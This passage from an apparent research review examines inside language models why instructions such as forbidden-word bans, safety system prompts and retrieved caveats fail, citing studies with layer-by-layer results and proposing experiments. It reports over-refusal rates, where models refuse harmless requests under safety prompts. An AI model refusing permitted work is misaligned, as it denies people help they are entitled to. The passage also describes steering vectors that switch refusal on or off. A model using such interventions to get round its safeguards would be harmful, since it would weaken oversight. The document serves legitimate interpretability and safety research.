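Ignoring these differences can produce false findings. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes an apparent difference between models in a research programme on refusals and moral judgement. The difference appeared only because one model was measured above the layer where its answer became fixed. The paper recommends that researchers report the depth of such a measurement relative to that layer in the model being measured.

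The depth that matters for a late instruction depends on where the model draws the conclusion. If it does so at the rule's own tokens, a swap test like Pola and Balasubramanian's could estimate how deep the conclusion can form and still be read. If it does so at the last token before the reply, the conclusion doesn't have to move to another token, so it can form deeper, as long as enough layers remain to change the answer. Reblitz-Richardson locates the refusal decision at such end-of-prompt tokens in four models, so the second case may matter more for rules that require a model to refuse.

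## Forbidden words that the last layers fail to suppress

A system prompt may forbid a particular word, such as a competitor's name. Such an instruction is among the easiest to study because the model has little to work out and a researcher can check compliance by searching the answer for the word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) traced such instructions through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cases where the model obeys and cases where it fails look alike until the last few layers, so the failures might seem to be clear examples of an instruction that comes too late.

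### Semantic pressure

Rana collected 2,500 prompts that call for a single word, including idioms, facts and common-sense statements. Examples are "Don't count your chickens before they ____" (hatch) and "You use scissors to ____ paper" (cut). The model completed each prompt with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt with the instruction, or 40,000 in total.

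Some words are harder to avoid than others. Rana calls the probability that the model produces the word when nothing forbids it the semantic pressure, $P_0$:

$$P_0 = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{prompt}) \; P(\text{the word ends here} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

The sum runs over the ways of writing the word, such as "cut" and "Cut", with or without a space in front. The second factor excludes longer words such as "cutting". In a made-up example, "cut" has a probability of 0.80 and the word ends there 95% of the time, while "Cut" has a probability of 0.10 and the word ends there 90% of the time. Then $P_0$ is 0.76 + 0.09 = 0.85.

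The share of answers that broke the rule rose with the pressure. Rana fitted this curve:

$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

At $P_0 = 0.1$ the bracket is −2.674, which gives a violation rate of 6.5%. At $P_0 = 0.9$ it is −0.466, which gives 38.6%. The observed rates follow the curve only roughly:

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Observed violations | Curve at the middle of the range |
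|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 10.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 26.5% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 38.6% |

A prompt counted as a failure if the model's most probable answer still used the forbidden word. There were 624 failures, 438 of them in the top pressure range. Even in that range, more than half of the answers avoided the word, so pressure alone doesn't determine which prompts fail. Rana therefore compared failures and successes at similar pressure.

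### What happens in the last six layers

Rana numbers the layers from 0 to 27. The expected word becomes probable under the logit lens at the prompt's last token only in layers 22 to 27. The lens may detect the word slightly late, but Agarwal, using swaps, also located the specific answer near the last layer of a smaller Qwen2.5 model.

In the top pressure range, without the instruction, the forbidden word's first token reached an average probability of 0.94 in prompts that later failed and 0.93 in those that later succeeded. With the instruction, it still reached 0.86 in the failures but only 0.22 in the successes, and the two groups separated only in the last layers.

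Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, as Rana acknowledges. A prompt counts as a failure when the forbidden word ends up with a high probability, so suppression will always look weaker in failures. But the definition doesn't determine the layer at which the groups separate or how much the model attends to the instruction.

The last token attended to the instruction almost equally in failures and successes. If the failures had occurred because the model failed to process the instruction, this attention should have been lower in them. The last token also attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it did so in 93% of successes too, so this pattern doesn't by itself explain the failures. The paper's first version, from January 2026, lacked this comparison with successes. Attention weights are only indirect evidence, but they give no sign that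 the model failed to process the instruction.

To find out which components raise or lower the word's score, Rana used direct logit attribution. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the word's final logit is a sum of contributions from every attention and feed-forward block. For a block that adds the vector $c$ at the last token, the contribution to word $X$ is

$$\text{contribution}(c) = \frac{\gamma \odot c}{\text{rms}(h^{L})} \cdot W_U[X]$$

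Here $W_U[X]$ is the word's entry in the unembedding matrix. The fraction applies the model's final rescaling, where $\gamma$ is a learned set of weights and $\text{rms}(h^{L})$ is the typical size of the numbers in the final state. These were the average contributions in layer 27 for high-pressure prompts with the instruction:

| Outcome | Feed-forward block | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +9.7 | −1.2 |
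| Failure | +12.4 | −0.8 |

Attention lowers the forbidden word's logit, while the feed-forward block raises it. The feed-forward difference is 2.7 logits, compared with 0.4 for attention.

Without the instruction, the contributions are nearly identical in successes and failures. A feed-forward block can't look at other tokens, so if it raises the forbidden word less in successes, attention must have already brought the instruction's effect into the state the block processes. It is therefore too simple to conclude that attention carries out the instruction while the feed-forward blocks work against it. The method also scores only the forbidden word. Raising that word by 9.7 logits has no effect on the answer if the block raises every competing word by the same amount.

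### What the last two layers can still undo

Rana next used activation patching on 250 prompts. In the run with the instruction, the patch replaced the last token's state at one layer with its state from the run without the instruction. The remaining layers then ran normally and could still attend to the instruction's tokens.

| Layer of the swap | Word's probability in failures | Word's probability in successes |
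|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | Changes by less than 0.01 | Changes by less than 0.01 |
| 18–19 | Falls by at most 0.01 | Rises by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 20–23 | Falls by 0.05 to 0.14 | Rises by 0.01 to 0.06 |
| 24–25 | Falls by 0.14 to 0.15 | Rises by 0.02 to 0.07 |
| 26–27 | Falls by 0.11 to 0.14 | Rises by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27 |

A swap after layer 27 replaces the finished output, so the rise of 0.38 is the instruction's whole effect in the successful cases. A swap after layer 25 removes the instruction's effect on the last token up to that point, but raises the word's probability by at most 0.07. Layers 26 and 27 must therefore produce about four fifths of the suppression themselves, by reading the instruction from earlier tokens. The test shows that these layers can do this, though they may do more than usual here because networks often compensate for a lost effect.

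This suggests that information arriving in the last layers can still be useful. In the experiments on "bank", context stopped mattering about halfway through the layers. A ban on a word can still change the answer in the last two layers, so the ban's critical window extends to the final layer.

In the failures, by contrast, erasing the instruction's influence made the forbidden word less likely, so the instruction had been making it more likely. But Rana drew equal numbers of prompts from each pressure range, which gives heavy weight to rare failures at low pressure. If a word has a probability of 0.05 without the instruction and becomes the top answer with it, the instruction must have raised its probability. These failures are real, but most failures in the full set occurred at high pressure.

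### Late or outweighed

Rana sorted all the prompts by how the instruction changed the word's probability:

| Effect of the instruction | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the probability | 27% | 13% |
| Lowered it by up to 0.1 | 33% | 33% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 40% | 54% |

The 40% of failures with a clear reduction fit the description of an outweighed instruction.

The failures with a small reduction are harder to classify, because a large change in log-odds barely moves a probability near 1. If the word's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.95, the change is only 0.049, but the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall from 6.9 to 2.9. In log-odds, that is about as large as the drop from 0.93 to 0.22 in the average high-pressure success. Some of these instructions may therefore have been strong but outweighed, while others may have been missing.

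Where the instruction raised the word's probability, the cause was probably that it named the word. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, found a similar effect inside other models. They measured how requests to leave out a word changed the last token's state. The average change pointed towards the word, and adding it to the model made the word more likely. They had more success when they computed the change for "include this word" and subtracted it at a single layer. In one example, this stopped the model from using "step", which it had used despite an instruction not to.

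The timing explanation could still be right. If the forbidden word becomes the leading candidate only around layer 22, the model has about six layers in which to correct it. An instruction that had shaped the last token's state by layer 15 might have kept the later feed-forward blocks from promoting the word so strongly. Rana's study doesn't rule this out, because no test moved the instruction's effect to an earlier layer.

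An experiment could distinguish an instruction that arrives too late from one that is too weak by adding the same extra suppression at two depths. For each failure in which the instruction had lowered the forbidden word's probability, researchers would record how the instruction changed the last token's state at layer 25. They would then add that change again at layer 25 in one run and at layer 15 in another. Timing would be the problem if the early addition prevented many more failures, whereas equal success at both layers would mean the instruction was too weak. A change taken from a prompt with a different forbidden word would serve as a control. As with back-patching, finding no effect from the early addition would be weak evidence.

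### Strengthening the correction without moving it

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the late half of that experiment. They asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which a good answer is another city. Each of eight models gave the same answer with "not" to 37–71% of the questions it had answered correctly without it. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The six open models repeated an original answer more often when they were more confident in it, much as violations rose with semantic pressure in Rana's study.

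In Gemma 3-12B, "not" first affected the tokens that specify the type of answer ("the capital of"), mainly in layers 8 to 11. Its effect reached the last token in layers 22 to 25, about halfway up the stack. Later components reduced support for "Madrid" and increased it for other cities.

The same changes occurred when the model wrongly repeated its answer, but they were weaker. One attention head in layer 31 normally attended to tokens such as "Spain", which help it retrieve the answer. The word "not" cut the share of its attention on these tokens from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures.

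Yoon and colleagues then doubled the changes that "not" had caused in selected feed-forward neurons. The share of failed cases that repeated the original answer fell from 100% to 58.6%. The changes stayed in their original layers, so this is the best evidence that a negated instruction can arrive in time and still be outweighed, although the remaining failures could have another cause.

Training also helped. Yoon and colleagues trained the model to make larger corrections when it was more confident in the original answer. The share of answers that changed under "not" rose from 58% to 97% on the type of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on five other question sets. The number of layers stayed the same, so depth was not a fixed barrier, though the training may have moved some of the processing to earlier layers.

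### Other studies of negation

Rana studied one mid-sized model and one-word answers, so the effect may occur at a different depth in other models or tasks. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the decisive layers are lower. When completing sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer in only 50.5% of cases, compared with 95.2% without "not". Yet "not" shifted its preference in the right direction 97.4% of the time.

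Attention around layer 14 of 32 brought suitable concepts to the last token, such as "solid" for "not gas". Attention around layer 17 then favoured words merely associated with the negated one, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". When Zhou and colleagues stopped attention from moving information between tokens in a chosen layer and all later ones, accuracy rose to 67.8%. This was the best result across all the layers they tried, so it is somewhat inflated. But blocking later attention could hardly have helped unless the model had already processed "not", so here too the negation seems to have arrived in time but been outweighed.

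Late attention helped Rana's model follow instructions but made Llama worse at it. The difference may come from the task, since "not an amphibian" describes the answer, while "do not use the word" restricts the reply.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, studied an instruction closer to Rana's, "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. By disabling attention heads one at a time, they found that the heads that most suppressed the word were in layers 8 to 13 and those that most promoted it were in layers 12 to 17. Heads above layer 20 generally mattered less. These results may be compatible with Rana's, because disabling a head can reveal where information about the instruction moves between tokens, whereas direct logit attribution shows where the model finally writes the effect into the word's score.

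The forbidden word is usually still present in the model's states. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect forbidden concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, and counted only replies that avoided those concepts. At the last token, the extra signal from the ban was strongest in layers 1 to 4 and then faded. Averaged over all tokens, it persisted through nearly the whole stack. But detecting a concept doesn't show that the model also represents the ban on it.

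Some small models behave as if the "not" were missing. In *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked models whether they agreed that someone in a dilemma "should" or "should not" take an action, such as robbing a store to pay for a daughter's surgery. Four open models with at most about 4 billion parameters agreed with the "should" version 24% of the time and the "should not" version 23%. One would expect nearly equal rates if "not" had no effect, though answers alone can't show what happened inside the models.

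### Wording, reasoning and filters

Rana suggests, but hasn't tested, replacing "do not say Paris" with a rule that doesn't name the word, such as "do not mention any cities". This might prevent failures in which the mention raises the word's probability, but it wouldn't strengthen a correction that is too weak. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) does report different patterns of compliance when the same restriction is phrased as a direct negation, a request to avoid something or an exclusion.

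Programming tasks show an effect similar to semantic pressure. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed more than 99% of constraints that matched their usual way of writing code, but compliance was about 9 percentage points lower for constraints that went against it. Changing how the prompt encoded the constraints didn't remove the gap.

Longer answers give a model more chances to use a forbidden word, but also more ways to express an idea without one. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using any of a list of related words. On 194 Italian cards, Gemma-3-4B broke no rule in 34% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, and in 91% when it did. When given the list, gpt-oss-20b complied 72% of the time without written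 reasoning and 97% with it. Reasoning would help whether an instruction acted too late or too weakly, so this gain doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

In another test, Candussio and colleagues left the list out of the prompt and pushed Gemma's states away from the forbidden concepts at layer 29, about 85% of the way through the model. Compliance rose from 34% to about 56%, so even an intervention this late had a considerable effect.

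The most reliable method for Gemma was a program that acted after the last layer and set the probability of the forbidden words and their related forms to zero. With it, 98.5% of the descriptions complied. Such a filter can't come too late or be outweighed, but it needs a list of words. No list could cover every way to name a dose, because the model can express the same dose as "400 mg", "two tablets" or "twice what you took this morning".

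## Safety system prompts that change few layers

A general safety rule is harder to trace than a ban on one word, because researchers have no single word whose score they can follow. They can instead run the same question with and without the rule and compare the model's states at every layer. Usama and Chang did this for 17 models in *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026). Safety prompts changed few layers, hardly more than an instruction such as "Respond to the user" did. They conclude that models register safety prompts without acting on them deeply.

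The finding is less alarming than it seems because most of the questions in the study had nothing to do with safety. A rule against helping with crimes should change very little when the user asks about something harmless.

### How much of the stack a prompt changes

The models came from eight families and had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each processed 100 general questions, first without a system prompt and then with each of 20 different ones, four in each of five categories. The questions called for facts, reasoning, creative writing or following instructions.

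To compare two runs at a layer, Usama and Chang used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between 0 and 1. Let $X$ hold the layer's states without the system prompt, one row per token, and let $Y$ hold the corresponding states with it. The bars mean that each column has had its average subtracted:

$$\text{CKA}(\bar{X}, \bar{Y}) = \frac{\lVert \bar{Y}^{\top}\bar{X} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \bar{X}^{\top}\bar{X} \rVert_F \; \lVert \bar{Y}^{\top}\bar{Y} \rVert_F}$$

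Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, the formula makes a table for each run of how similar each token's state is to every other token's, then compares the two tables. The score is 1 if the tables match, apart from overall scale.

Penetration depth is the share of layers whose average CKA falls below 0.95, so a 32-layer model with eight such layers scores 25%. Despite the name, it doesn't measure how far up the stack those layers lie. These are the averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

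| Category | Example | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor" | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points" | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT" | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety" | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "Respond to the user" | 4.9% |

The difference between safety and minimal prompts was not statistically significant. Persona prompts also changed more layers than safety prompts in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, persona prompts changed 81.5% of layers and safety prompts changed 9.1%. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the figures were 33.0% and 5.1% (about four of its 80 layers).

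Usama and Chang also compared the restrictive safety prompts with a permissive one, "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." For each model, they correlated the layer-by-layer CKA values under the two kinds of prompt. The correlation averaged 0.997, and they concluded that the two kinds of instruction engage nearly identical pathways.

Usama and Chang also trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify a system prompt's category from how it changed the states. In the 14 smaller models, the classifier was right more than 85% of the time at every layer and 97.8% on average, compared with 21% for guessing. They therefore describe safety prompts as "seen" but not deeply "acted upon".

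### Why a low score doesn't mean that a model ignored the rule

If a user asks why the sky is blue, a model playing a Shakespearean actor has to change nearly every word of its usual reply, while a model with a rule against helping hackers should answer as usual, whether it understood the rule or ignored it. The persona results fit this explanation, since the Shakespearean actor reached 61.2% and the kindergarten teacher, whose style is closer to a chatbot's, reached only 36.2%.

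CKA is also insensitive to small changes. Usama and Chang prove that the drop in the score grows with the square of the change in the states, so halving a small change cuts the drop to about a quarter. CKA can miss larger changes too. Suppose all the variation between tokens lies along one direction, with variance 1, and a system prompt adds an unrelated signal with variance 0.3. CKA is then $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}$, or about 0.96, and the layer counts as unchanged.

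If a prompt adds the same vector to every token, CKA doesn't change, because subtracting the column averages removes that vector. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues added one such vector to every token's state at a single layer, which made chat models refuse harmless requests, such as one about the benefits of yoga. CKA would be exactly 1 at that layer, so it would not reveal the intervention there, though it might show a difference at later layers.

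Usama and Chang chose the 0.95 threshold because CKA scores under identical prompts averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. They put the threshold about 300 standard deviations below that average, but by these figures it is about 16 below. Either way, the threshold is so far outside the noise that a real change lowering CKA to 0.96 counts as no change. The models rank in nearly the same order at other thresholds, but this doesn't show that safety and minimal prompts would still look alike at 0.99.

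The correlation of 0.997 is between two lists of CKA scores, not between the states themselves. For small changes, CKA depends mainly on their size, so a prompt that pushes the states towards refusal and one that pushes them equally far towards compliance would score almost the same. Correlation also ignores scale, so drops of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 correlate perfectly with drops of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. Restrictive and permissive prompts could therefore still have opposite effects in the same layers. The permissive prompt is also one of the four in the safety category, so the 7.3% average includes both restrictive and permissive instructions.

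The classifier saw 19 prompts, each paired with 100 questions. Unless Usama and Chang held out whole prompts from the training data, which they don't mention doing, it could have succeeded by recognising the 19 wordings. That would show that traces of the prompt persist in every layer, but not that any layer represents how the rule applies to the question.

Usama and Chang tested cause and effect by taking states from the run without a system prompt and using them to replace those in the five layers with the lowest CKA, then in the five with the highest. In 16 of the 17 models, the first replacement changed the output more. But they measured the output by the share of lines that looked like code, on ten requests for Python code, such as a function that reverses a string. This can reveal that a model has lost a format instruction, but it doesn't measure refusals. The test is also partly circular,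 because replacing a state with a nearly identical one can hardly change anything.

### Whether safety prompts act late

Usama and Chang also describe safety prompts as late-stage filters, which would make timing part of the problem. Penetration depth can't show this because it counts the layers a prompt changes regardless of their position.

They come closer to measuring timing with what they call the integration point, the step between layers where CKA falls most steeply. It is in the first 6% of layers in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, and in the last 6% in Phi-3.5, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and all the Qwen models except the largest.

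A system prompt can affect a model's layers well before a late integration point. In OLMo-2-7B, system prompts pushed an average of 22 of the 32 layers below the threshold, and only two layers lie in the last 6%, so most of the affected layers must come before the steepest fall. The integration point also doesn't mark the last layer at which the model can use an instruction. Unlike the instruction onset that Pola and Balasubramanian measured, it involves no intervention, and Usama and Chang don't report it separately for safety prompts.

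### A test on requests that trigger the rule

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, came closer to a fair test, because half of their questions were ones a safety prompt should affect. They collected 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs with the same verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. Eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters answered them with and without three safety prompts. These are some of the results for the safety prompt that Meta published with Llama 2:

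| Model | Harmful questions answered, no prompt | With prompt | Harmless questions refused, no prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca 2 | 54% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 65% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% |

Where a safety prompt applied, it often had a large effect. These models are old, and the wording mattered, since a shorter version of the same prompt lowered Mistral's rate only to 55%. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models merely represent such prompts without changing their answers.

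Zheng and colleagues also examined the last input token's state at the top layer. Harmful and harmless questions were already easy to tell apart there without a safety prompt, and adding a prompt made them no more distinct. It mostly moved the states for both kinds of question in the direction associated with refusal. Where this movement began can't be determined from the top layer, so the study doesn't measure at which layers a safety prompt acts.

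Recent models behave in a similar way. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. They separated a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, $d'$, from its reluctance to refuse, $c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

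$H$ is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe ones it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The average $c$ was 0.302 for prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 for prompts that stressed answering. It was lower for the refusing prompts in all 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, although these two answered only about 30 requests per prompt. The effects on $d'$ were smaller and less consistent.

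For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, that shift in $c$ would raise the refusal rate from 74% to 82% on unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% on safe ones. Most replies would stay the same. A safety prompt can therefore have a large effect on borderline requests but little effect on an average over general questions.

A test of where in the stack a rule takes effect would need requests that the model answers by default but the rule forbids. Plainly harmful requests are a poor choice for a model like Llama 2 Chat, which refused them all without any safety prompt. The pharmacy's rule about doses works better, because a model would normally answer. Researchers could run a dose question and a question about opening hours, each with and without the rule, and measure at every layer how far the last token's state points towards refusal. If $r$ is that measurement, the effect specific to the rule is

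$$\Delta_\ell = \left(r^{\text{dose}}_{\text{rule}} - r^{\text{dose}}_{\text{no rule}}\right) - \left(r^{\text{hours}}_{\text{rule}} - r^{\text{hours}}_{\text{no rule}}\right)$$

Suppose that at layer 14 the rule raises $r$ from 1 to 4 for the dose question and from 0 to 1 for the opening-hours question. Then $\Delta_{14}$ is 3 − 1 = 2. Subtracting the increase for the opening-hours question removes any caution that the rule adds regardless of the question.

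This measurement would still show only what can be decoded. To find out whether a failed rule arrived too late or was outweighed, the researchers would also need the attention-blocking and back-patching tests from the returns-policy example. They would have to analyse the failures separately, since those are the cases to explain.

### Where models decide to refuse

Usama and Chang suggest that safety prompts change so little because a model can refuse by altering a single direction near the output. They cite Arditi and colleagues for this, but that study doesn't place the direction near the output.

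Arditi and colleagues searched 13 chat models for a direction that controls refusal. At each layer, they subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average state for harmful ones, using the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's message and the reply. The most effective direction came from 26% of the way through the layers in Llama-2 70B, 78% in Qwen 72B and somewhere in between in the other models. In Llama-3 8B, it came from layer 12 of 32. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction found there might only promote the first word of a refusal, such as "I". The best layer for an intervention isn't necessarily where the model decides whether to refuse, but these results give no evidence that it does so in the last layers.

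Recognising harm and deciding to refuse are also separate steps. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template that follows it. When a model complied with a harmful request, its state at the end of the request still resembled its states for other harmful requests, but its state at the end of the template resembled its states for requests it accepts.

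Zhao and colleagues then shifted the states of harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Shifting them along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to yes, but shifting them along the refusal direction generally didn't, although it makes models refuse. This is better evidence than CKA that a model can recognise something and fail to act on it, but it concerns the harm in a request, not a rule in a system prompt. It also doesn't show whether the failure occurs because the harm signal reaches the template token too late or because it is outweighed there.

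To tell these apart, we need to know how late in the layers the model's decision can still be changed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured this at the template token just before the reply, by transferring moral content between matched requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing harmful content lowered the refusal signal in layers below 15 but had no consistent effect at layer 16, halfway through the model. In OLMo-3-7B, removing it still lowered the signal at the layer where the study measured that model's decision.

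Adding harmful content at layer 16 still raised Llama's refusal signal, so the decision could still change in one direction, toward refusal. A rule that demands a refusal might therefore still work at a depth where information that should cancel one comes too late. The Llama result is based on 36 pairs of requests and describes a signal inside the model, not its replies.

Other methods point to different layers in the same model. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) traces refusal in Llama-3.1-8B mainly to feed-forward components in layers 1 to 6 and in the final layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that the model's harmfulness and refusal directions differ most in late layers. Activity in late layers may relate more to the wording of a refusal than to the decision to refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found features for the content of requests, such as step-by-step guides, at layer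 9 of 42, and features for apologies and safety warnings at layer 31.

Many components seem to contribute to a refusal, and a late layer can still change the outcome. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) tested individual attention heads by copying a head's output from a prompt the model answered into one it refused. The most effective heads, in layers 25 to 30, each reversed at most 3 of 49 unnecessary refusals, and no head reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. Steering all of layer 30 cut unnecessary refusals from 55% to about 18%.

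Most of this work studies refusals of dangerous requests, and refusals based on an operator's rule may work differently. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that they have different directions. Safety refusals were more like one another than like refusals for lack of ability or information. A model that declines to name a dose because the pharmacy forbids it might not use the direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

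Usama and Chang also expect safety training to change mainly the layers close to the output, because a model is judged by its replies during that training. There is little direct evidence on this, and it suggests that tuning acts mainly through the middle layers. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, copied states from the tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the untuned version, one layer at a time, and measured how much more the model favoured replies that people had preferred. The effect was concentrated around layer 8 of 16. But the study covered only one small model and 80 pairs of replies, which concerned helpfulness as well as harm. Layer 8 also stood out in a follow-up regression, but its coefficient was negative, so larger changes there were associated with smaller gains.

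### Strengthening the system prompt inside the model

If system prompts have too little influence, researchers can try to increase it directly. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, did this for conflicts such as a system prompt that asks for English and a user who asks for French. Their method, V-Steer, has three steps:

1. Run the prompt once and use direct logit attribution to measure how much each attention head draws on the system's instruction and on the user's when predicting the first word of the reply.
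2. Select the heads that draw more on the user's instruction.
3. In those heads, multiply the cached values of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25, then generate the reply.

On simple conflicts added to ordinary tasks, obedience to the system prompt rose from 6.6% to 85.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.9% to 92.0% in Llama-3.1-70B. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt never raised obedience above 32%, and it hardly changed which heads favoured the user.

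V-Steer changes the strength of each signal but leaves it in its original layer. If the system's instruction had been unusable until after the critical window, amplifying it in earlier layers would have done little. The gains suggest that in these conflicts the system's instruction usually arrived in time but was outweighed by the user's. But part of the gain may come from weakening the user's instruction, which could give a late signal less to overcome.

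How often later instructions override a system prompt also depends on the model. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found in *Position, Role or Label?* that later instructions overrode a policy in the system message in most conflicts, in every Qwen model they tested. gpt-oss followed the policy in most of the conflicts in which it acted. Qwen and gpt-oss are both transformers, so layer order can't be the whole explanation.

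The gains from V-Steer were smaller on safety. Zeng and colleagues also tested it on IHEval, a set of conflicts between instructions from different sources, and compared it with fine-tuning on RealGuardrails, a dataset with realistic system prompts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, rules | Llama-3.1-8B, safety | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, safety |
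|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 15.2% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
| V-Steer | 70.8% | 39.1% | 54.8% | 30.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 25.2% | 77.1% | 24.9% | 61.2% |

Strengthening the signal worked better for rules, and fine-tuning worked better for safety. This may be because an instruction about language or format needs little interpretation, while a safety instruction helps only if the model recognises that a request falls under it. If the model doesn't recognise this, strengthening the signal can't help, but training might. Another possible reason is that the fine-tuning data resembled the safety items more closely.

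When the system's and the user's instructions agreed, V-Steer also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores on the two kinds of safety item by 7.5 and 8.6 percentage points. A simpler version, which boosts the whole system prompt and weakens the whole user message, lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 8.5 points. A gentler setting lowered it by only 1.9 points and still raised obedience from 6.8% to 60.6%.

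V-Steer can select heads from any layer, so it can't show whether some layers are better places to intervene. Work that steers one layer at a time suggests the best layer depends on the instruction. For Gemma-2-9B, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) used layer 9 of 42 for bullet lists, layer 21 for JSON and layer 39 for highlighted sections. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), the most sensitive layers were in the early and middle parts of the stack for general instructions, but at both ends for another task.

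Usama and Chang recommend steering the layers that safety prompts leave unchanged, but they didn't test this. A direct test would use questions like the one about doses and apply V-Steer's boost only in the lower half of the layers in one run and only in the upper half in another. If the rule were processed too late, its tokens would contain little useful information to amplify in the lower half, and a boost in the upper half would come after the question's tokens had stopped attending to them. Neither boost would then help much, whereas at least one should help if the rule were being outweighed.

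## Retrieved facts and caveats that lose to memory or to the user

A model can disregard a retrieved document just as it can disregard a system prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. This gives the model information it didn't learn in training. If a passage contradicts something the model learned, the contradiction is called a knowledge conflict.

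Suppose a user asks the pharmacy's assistant whether they can crush an "XR" tablet that is hard to swallow. The model has memorised the rule that people can crush most tablets. The program retrieves the medicine's leaflet, which contains the same rule followed by "This does not apply to the slow-release version." XR means slow-release, but the model replies "yes". As with the returns policy, the caveat may have been missing from the model's computation, it may have arrived too late to shape the answer, or the memorised rule may have outweighed it.

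Most experiments use a simpler conflict, in which the prompt directly contradicts a memorised fact, as with the renamed capitals in the study of "bank".

### How often memory wins

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several published rates of how often models answer from memory or from the prompt, and they differ widely. In a 2021 study that swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 study that used fluently written false passages, models followed the passage 96% of the time. Another study put 50 to 100 passages in the prompt and found memorised answers in fewer than 3.6% of cases. Models therefore seem to follow the prompt more often when its evidence is stronger, which suggests that the prompt and memory compete, although a clearly written passage may also take fewer layers to interpret.

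Following the text can also produce wrong answers. On questions that call for memorised knowledge, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when plausible text contradicted that knowledge.

An answer that cites a passage may still come from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports that when models were asked again without the passage, they still produced the same value for 33–84% of the claims classed as memorised and 10–60% of those classed as coming from the passage. When the passage was in the prompt, the measured signals were not useful for distinguishing the two kinds of claim. Researchers therefore have to compare runs with and without a passage to find out whether it affected the answer.

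### Competition in the later layers

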